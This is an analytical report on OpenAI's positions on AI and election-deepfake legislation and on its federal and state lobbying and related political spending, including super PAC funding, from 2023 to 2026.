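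The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI's support for "parts" of the bill may not extend to this power. The bill was still at an early stage when Lehane spoke. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and records its referral to two House committees on 23 July.

Stanciuc was sceptical of OpenAI's wider call for regulation, saying that a company asking for rules "is usually asking to be regulated in a particular way". McKay had raised the worry that such rules keep out smaller competitors when discussing OpenAI's endorsements in 2024. Lehane replied in September that the federal rules should apply only to the handful of rich laboratories building the most capable systems, and should leave start-ups and most open models alone. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds largely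 follow this principle. This answers the worry about competition fairly well, though a start-up that grew large enough would face costs that OpenAI never had at that size.

### "Speed limits"

Before the midterms, OpenAI prepared another set of proposals to release afterward. Lehane told VandeHei and Allen that the company would talk "more and more about the concept of speed limits", meaning mandatory safeguards to keep people in control of the most powerful systems. He had already called for shared standards on when developers should slow down or stop in his September post.

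These could become the most expensive rules OpenAI has supported, because delaying a model could cost it far more than an audit. But the preview contained no threshold at which a company would have to slow down, and no details of who would enforce it. A requirement that applied to every laboratory would also spare OpenAI the risk of slowing down alone. Until a bill sets a specific threshold, the idea is weak evidence that OpenAI accepts costly regulation.

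### Preemption since March 2025

Throughout this period, OpenAI has wanted federal law to override state AI laws, but it now asks for a more limited override and offers more in return.

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that the federal government override state AI laws and offer companies a voluntary framework. According to Fortune (2025), the framework would have given AI companies a single point of contact with the government but would not have set rules. States then had 741 AI bills pending. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* was sympathetic to the request and warned that companies might face 50 different sets of standards and reporting rules. That is a fair argument for a federal law, but OpenAI's proposal would have removed binding state rules without adding binding federal ones.

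Critics repeated this point when OpenAI asked California for its shortcut that August. The blogger nomadsvagabonds wrote in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that the federal framework OpenAI wanted to place above state law did not exist, and that OpenAI had not put significant lobbying resources into creating one.

This criticism was stronger in 2025 than it is now. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law that would build on the California, New York and Illinois laws and make CAISI the main federal body for AI safety. Its policy agenda, published the next day, limited preemption to state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", and only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. In July, Lehane added that states should keep experimenting in other areas, including child safety and electricity. In September, OpenAI emailed congressional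 offices to urge them to pass a safety law, according to IAPP.

Lehane has also become more willing to let states act in the meantime. In July he argued that states should not carry out highly technical reviews. Eight weeks later he endorsed SB 813, but repeated that he would prefer federal rules on independent assessments.

### Whether federal law would displace state deepfake laws

A broad federal preemption law could override many state laws on political deepfakes. The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) quoted Ben Winters, a consumer lawyer who thought a ten-year moratorium then before Congress could stop California from enforcing its laws on deepfakes aimed at voters. OpenAI's March 2025 request could have had a similar effect, depending on how Congress wrote the law, since Fortune's account of the request mentioned no exception for election laws.

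The proposals OpenAI supported in 2026 are much safer for these laws:

- **The NO FAKES Act** exempts them explicitly. It would displace some state laws on voice and likeness, but not state statutes that specifically regulate "an election-related digital replica".
- **The FRONTIER Act** does not mention them in the summary of its preemption clause, but would probably leave them alone. It would stop states from putting new duties on developers only in transparency about catastrophic risks, audits and incident reporting, and it preserves state rules on how people use AI. Minnesota's ban on spreading deepfakes is such a rule.
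- **The draft Great American AI Act**, an earlier proposal from the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsors, is less clear. It would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the clause could cover several state laws that put obligations on developers. A ban on distributing deepfakes would probably survive, but a law requiring AI companies to embed provenance data might not. Lehane called many of the sponsors' provisions "worthy of support" in July, without mentioning this clause.

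The Deceptive AI Act itself may be a bigger threat to state deepfake laws than any of these. It would become part of FECA, whose rules "supersede and preempt" state law on elections to federal office. Someone who made a deepfake of a Senate candidate could argue that only the federal ban applied, even if the state's law was stricter or carried criminal penalties. Courts have generally read FECA's clause narrowly, and the bill preserves a candidate's other remedies, so the argument might well fail. State laws would still protect candidates for state office even if it succeeded. The bill's sponsors could have settled the question by adding a sentence like the one in the NO FAKES Act.

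### Other AI companies

Klobuchar's 2024 list of companies supporting the ban included OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, but not Google or Anthropic. It is unclear whether Google or Anthropic has taken a position on the ban, or whether any of these companies besides OpenAI has taken a position on the Election Administrators Act.

More companies have taken a public position on the NO FAKES Act. The sponsors' list of supporters includes OpenAI, Google's YouTube, IBM and TikTok, but not Microsoft or Anthropic. YouTube's support is the most striking, because the bill's takedown duties would fall heavily on it. But YouTube has handled copyright claims at a large scale for nearly two decades, so it could meet those duties more easily than a smaller site.

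A company's position on the election bills does not reliably predict its position on rules for AI developers. In 2024, OpenAI backed the proposed ban on deceptive AI election content but opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Anthropic came to support SB 1047 but was not on Senator Klobuchar's list of the ban's supporters.

### Two readings of the endorsement

OpenAI's record since 2024 gives some support to each of two explanations for its endorsement of the election bills. The sceptical one is that OpenAI endorsed them because they impose duties on other people. The more generous one is that OpenAI broadly supports regulation, including rules that are burdensome for OpenAI itself.

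| When OpenAI took a position | Measure | Position | What it would require of OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Senate bills on AI standards, education and research | Supported | Nothing |
| 2024 | AB 3211, California | Supported | Marking AI-made media |
| 2024 | SB 1047, California | Opposed | Safety plans, a shutdown capability and audits |
| 2024 to 2026 | NO FAKES Act | Supported | Little, unless it hosts users' uploads |
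| 2025 | SB 53, California | Sought an easier way to comply, later supported | Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents |
| 2025 | RAISE Act, New York | Pressed for changes, later supported | Much the same as SB 53 |
| May 2026 | SB 315, Illinois | Supported | Independent audits as well |
| June 2026 | EU code on AI-generated content | Supported | Marking AI-made media |
| June 2026 | DEFIANCE Act | Supported | No specific duty for AI companies |
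| September 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Supported | Nothing directly |
| September 2026 | AB 1864, California | Supported | Nothing |
| September 2026 | SB 1119, California | Supported | Age checks, risk assessments and audits |
| September 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Supported in part | Continuing outside assessment, with large fines |

The sceptical reading fits the record up to the end of 2025 quite well. OpenAI supported bills that demanded little of it, opposed the one that would have burdened it most, and tried to reduce the requirements of the next two. AB 3211 is the main exception, though it would have required fairly little extra work, since OpenAI had started adding provenance data to its images that year.

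The same reading, that OpenAI wanted duties only for others, fits its positions poorly from May 2026 onwards. It endorsed audits in Illinois that even its critics expected it to resist, and it backed a federal bill under which it could owe $1 million a day. OpenAI may have concluded that strict rules were coming anyway and that it was better to help write them, but the audits would bind it just as tightly. Lehane came close to admitting this motive in the case of the states when he told Politico that the question was never whether they would regulate but "what kind" of rules they would choose.

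OpenAI's support for other AI legislation is more limited than a generous reading suggests. The company often announced its support after a bill had passed or could no longer be changed, and it backed only parts of the FRONTIER Act. It still prefers rules that match what it already does. None of the state safety laws it supports creates much new liability if a model causes a disaster.

The endorsement itself does little to decide between the two readings, because a bill that places no burden on OpenAI would appeal to the company whether it wanted to avoid regulation or welcomed it. The timing slightly favours the sceptical reading. OpenAI first backed the ban in May 2024, the same year it opposed SB 1047, so its support for the ban did not result from its later acceptance of audits.

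An election bill that imposed duties on AI developers would be a much better test. It could, for example, require them to refuse requests for realistic fakes of candidates, or to help victims trace where a deepfake came from. OpenAI has supported the tracing requirement in principle but has not endorsed a federal election bill that includes it.

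## OpenAI's lobbying and political spending

OpenAI could endorse the two election bills without spending money or lobbying for them, so the endorsement alone doesn't show how much the company wanted them to pass. OpenAI's federal lobbying reports are the best available evidence of any further effort. Its lobbyists reported work on the Deceptive AI Act in early 2024, before the first endorsement. No published account of the 2026 reports appears to mention either election bill, but the reports contain too little detail to rule out lobbying on one.

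### What a lobbying report contains

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that employs lobbyists must report to Congress every quarter. In its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last three months of 2025, OpenAI reported expenses of $890,000 and named four employees who had lobbied both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments. It chose three subject codes from a standard list and added a few words under each, such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright".

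The form has one box for total expenses, and filers don't have to divide the total by subject or bill. It has no box for the client's position, so a company that spent the quarter lobbying against a bill could file the same report as one that lobbied for it.

Lobbyists enter bill numbers in the reports' free-text field for specific issues. The law requires them only as far as practicable, and OpenAI gave none for that quarter. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) warn in *Generative Influence*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, that searching the reports for particular phrases therefore misses some lobbying. Their example is a company that lobbies on data centres but writes only "energy infrastructure". A lobbyist who discussed the Deceptive AI Act could similarly have written only "artificial intelligence".

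Filers can also list bills they are no longer working on. A client unrelated to OpenAI still listed S. 2770, the version of the ban that had lapsed in January 2025, in its report for the first quarter of 2026 on the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026) form. The report also listed about 25 other bills, many of which had lapsed too. The client had probably copied an old list, so a bill's presence in a report is not firm evidence of recent work on it.

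OpenAI did not have to report its election post as lobbying, because the law exempts statements to the public. It also doesn't have to name every employee who talks to lawmakers, since an employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for the company in a quarter. According to the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed in June 2026 that chief executive Sam Altman would meet administration officials and lawmakers of both parties to discuss AI. If Altman raised the election bills in those meetings, that might not appear in the company's lobbying report.

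### Spending since 2023

OpenAI began federal lobbying in autumn 2023. It hired the law firm DLA Piper in October and Akin Gump in November, according to Bloomberg Law. Akin Gump's team included Reggie Babin, a former chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, who later supported the ban. Akin Gump, as one of OpenAI's lobbying firms, also published the account of the 2024 committee votes that conflicts with press reports.

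OpenAI's spending rose from just under $1.8 million in 2024 to nearly $3 million in 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile of Chris Lehane. The group's profile of Altman puts the total for 2023 to 2025 at $5.01 million, which leaves about $250,000 for 2023.

OpenAI spent $560,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, roughly $600,000 in the second, $920,000 in the third and $890,000 in the fourth. Its quarterly spending first passed $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The table, which compares OpenAI with three competitors, also uses Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and, for Meta and Google in 2025, *Big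 AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026).

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Nearly $3 million | $3.1 million | $26.29 million | $13.10 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.6 million | $7.1 million | $2.9 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.97 million | $5.99 million | $3.57 million |

Anthropic's lobbying spending started at about the same level as OpenAI's, with $210,000 in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI, but both still spend much less than the older technology companies. Eleven technology companies and their leading trade groups spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).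 OpenAI spent $2.2 million in those six months, about a twentieth as much.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That increase implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the companies' own totals for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million, apparently because the group added the fees that outside firms reported. A company's own total is supposed to include those fees, so the combined figure may count some money twice. OpenAI's spending probably rose again, but this figure doesn't show by how much.

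About a third of OpenAI's first-quarter total may have gone to outside firms. The Revolving Door Project lists payments of $150,000 to Miller Strategies, $80,000 to Akin Gump, and $50,000 each to DLA Piper and Mercury Public Affairs. The firms described their work in broad terms such as "AI policy issues".

OpenAI spent $1.2 million on lobbying in the quarter when it endorsed the two election bills, its highest quarterly total up to then. That figure doesn't measure what it spent on them. OpenAI was dealing with government delays to its newest model, as Axios reported, and preparing to sell shares to the public. It also had a large stake in copyright law. Any of these would have mattered more to its business than the bills, which placed no duties on it.

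Critics see the spending as an attempt to prevent regulation. The Revolving Door Project describes OpenAI's first-quarter lobbying as money spent "to stymie regulation". This is plausible for some of it, given OpenAI's record on state bills, but the spending total can't establish it because it doesn't show which positions the money supported. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is too strong, and the same article notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. Steinhauser makes a better, narrower point that AI companies can pay for far more access to Congress than the members of the public who want stricter rules, whatever position the companies take on a given bill. In 2025, corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the lobbying relationships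 on AI that Tanglis and O'Grady counted.

### The election bills in the filings

ProPublica's *Lobbying Arrangements* shows that by April 2024, OpenAI's in-house lobbyists had reported lobbying on S. 2770, the first version of the ban. The company did not endorse the bill until mid-May. The bill also appears in ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a record from around June 2024 of work by two outside lobbyists, Tony Samp and Steven Phillips. That record lists three other AI bills but not the Election Administrators Act.

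OpenAI most likely lobbied for the ban in those months, since it endorsed the bill soon afterwards. It may also have wanted changes, but the reports can't show whether it asked for any of the revisions the Rules Committee made in May.

Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, names the Deceptive AI Act among the bills OpenAI lobbied on in the third quarter of 2025, when the company reported $920,000 in lobbying spending. But the list also includes the NO FAKES Act of 2024 and other bills from the previous Congress. It looks like a list of every bill OpenAI had ever reported, so it is poor evidence that anyone at OpenAI worked on the Deceptive AI Act that summer.

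OpenAI named no bills in its lobbying report for the last quarter of 2025. Axios found that the company listed AI and copyright, cybersecurity, and cloud computing and infrastructure as topics in its report for the first quarter of 2026.

OpenAI's lobbying report for April to June 2026 is the most important, because OpenAI endorsed both bills on 27 May. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed lobbying on copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. Stan gives a similar list for OpenAI and Anthropic together, adding defence procurement. Neither account mentions elections, deepfakes or a bill number. A reporter could have left out a bill, but OpenAI probably used the same general wording as in its report for the end of 2025, which listed nearly the same subjects and had no bill numbers.

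The two bills' current numbers (S. 1213, H.R. 5272 and S. 2346) do not appear in the filings and accounts described here. According to Gold's headline for the third quarter, the AI companies were talking about antitrust.

On this evidence, OpenAI did more for the ban in 2024 than in 2026, and there is no sign that it ever lobbied for the Election Administrators Act. The second conclusion is less certain because OpenAI said it supported that bill for cybersecurity reasons, and the cybersecurity lobbying it reported in the second quarter could easily have included a conversation about the bill. There was also little for a lobbyist to do in 2026, since both bills were stuck in a committee whose chairman had opposed the ban. OpenAI's four in-house lobbyists would reasonably have worked on something with better prospects.

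### State lobbying and trade groups

The federal reports don't include OpenAI's spending in the states. The Revolving Door Project counts over $300,000 in California for the 2025–2026 legislative session and nearly $140,000 in New York in 2025. In Texas, OpenAI spent between $898,880 and $1.69 million in 2025 and 2026, according to the group's profile of Altman. The Texas figure is a range because lobbyists there report their pay in ranges. Unlike OpenAI's recent federal reports, the California and New York records list specific bills, including the safety bills SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

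OpenAI also belongs to the trade association TechNet and is a partner of another industry group, the Chamber of Progress. Both lobbied in California against AB 1064, a bill to restrict children's access to chatbots, which Governor Newsom vetoed. A group's position may not be that of every member. OpenAI doesn't have to report a trade group's lobbying bill by bill, so a group could have used some of OpenAI's money to lobby for or against the election bills without this appearing in OpenAI's own reports.

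### Leading the Future

The largest political spending connected to OpenAI goes through Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna had given it $25 million by July 2026, about a third of its funding, according to the Revolving Door Project. That is five times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is another major donor.

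The group works through two other super PACs, one for each party. By early July, Think Big had spent over $15 million across ten Democratic House races, and American Mission had spent over $8 million across 18 Republican races for the House and Senate.

About half of the Democratic money went into one primary, in which Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who was running for a House seat in New York on an AI safety platform. Bores won 35 percent of the vote and lost to Micah Lasher by just over 4,000 votes. The margin was small enough that the spending could have decided the race, but Lasher also had the endorsement of Jerry Nadler, the district's retiring congressman, and might have won anyway.

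Bores is also the closest link between the group and deepfake legislation. As a member of the New York State Assembly, he sponsored the RAISE Act and, in 2025, a bill to require provenance data on AI-made media. OpenAI says it supports provenance rules of that kind and now supports the RAISE Act too, but its president helped pay for a campaign against Bores. The group's dispute with him was about safety rules for AI developers, and there is no sign that the deepfake bill was the reason for the campaign.

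Leading the Future does not appear to have taken a position on election deepfakes or on either of the bills OpenAI endorsed. Its spending could still affect the bills indirectly, because a Congress with more members who dislike AI regulation might be less willing to pass the ban. However, a candidate could oppose rules for developers and still want to punish people who fake a politician's voice.

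OpenAI's global affairs team said on 1 June 2026 that the company "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations". The Revolving Door Project thinks this conflicts with Brockman's donations and with a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane took part in "initial conversations" about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. It also credits Lehane with setting up the super PAC.

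The quoted evidence doesn't fully support that claim. Lehane could have joined the first discussions without directing anything now, and Brockman gave the money personally. The part about visibility is harder to accept, because Brockman is one of the most senior people at OpenAI and one of the super PAC's biggest donors, so he presumably knows something about its plans. Voters and lawmakers may also see little difference between a company and its president. A senator deciding how to vote on an AI bill has reason to care what Brockman thinks, even if OpenAI itself has never given the super PAC money.

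The wider totals are less useful for judging OpenAI. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that by the end of June, the two biggest AI political committees had raised more than $200 million and spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from a few individuals, including Altman and Brockman. These donors have different aims, and Anthropic, for example, has funded a group that supports candidates who favour stricter AI rules.

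The Campaign Legal Center argues that such spending drowns out the public on issues including deepfake political ads. The group strongly supported the ban in 2024, but it objects to a handful of companies and executives having so much influence over which AI laws pass. That objection would apply even if they used some of that influence to support a good bill.

### OpenAI's own committee and Altman's donations

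OpenAI has founded and funded one political committee itself, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition in California. After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure with stricter protections for children, and OpenAI filed a rival measure. The two then agreed on a compromise, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and OpenAI created the committee to build support for it. According to the Revolving Door Project, critics accused the committee of astroturfing, or presenting a company's campaign as a grassroots movement.

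The committee's subject was child safety, so it is not evidence that OpenAI worked on election deepfakes. But it shows what OpenAI can do when it wants a particular law, which in this case included drafting its own text, negotiating with an opponent and paying for a campaign. OpenAI is not known to have done anything comparable for either election bill.

Altman has also given money personally, including $1 million to President Trump's inaugural fund. Tools for Humanity, a start-up that Altman co-founded and chairs, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. These donations may have improved Altman's access to the White House, but there is no evidence that he has used it to promote the election bills.
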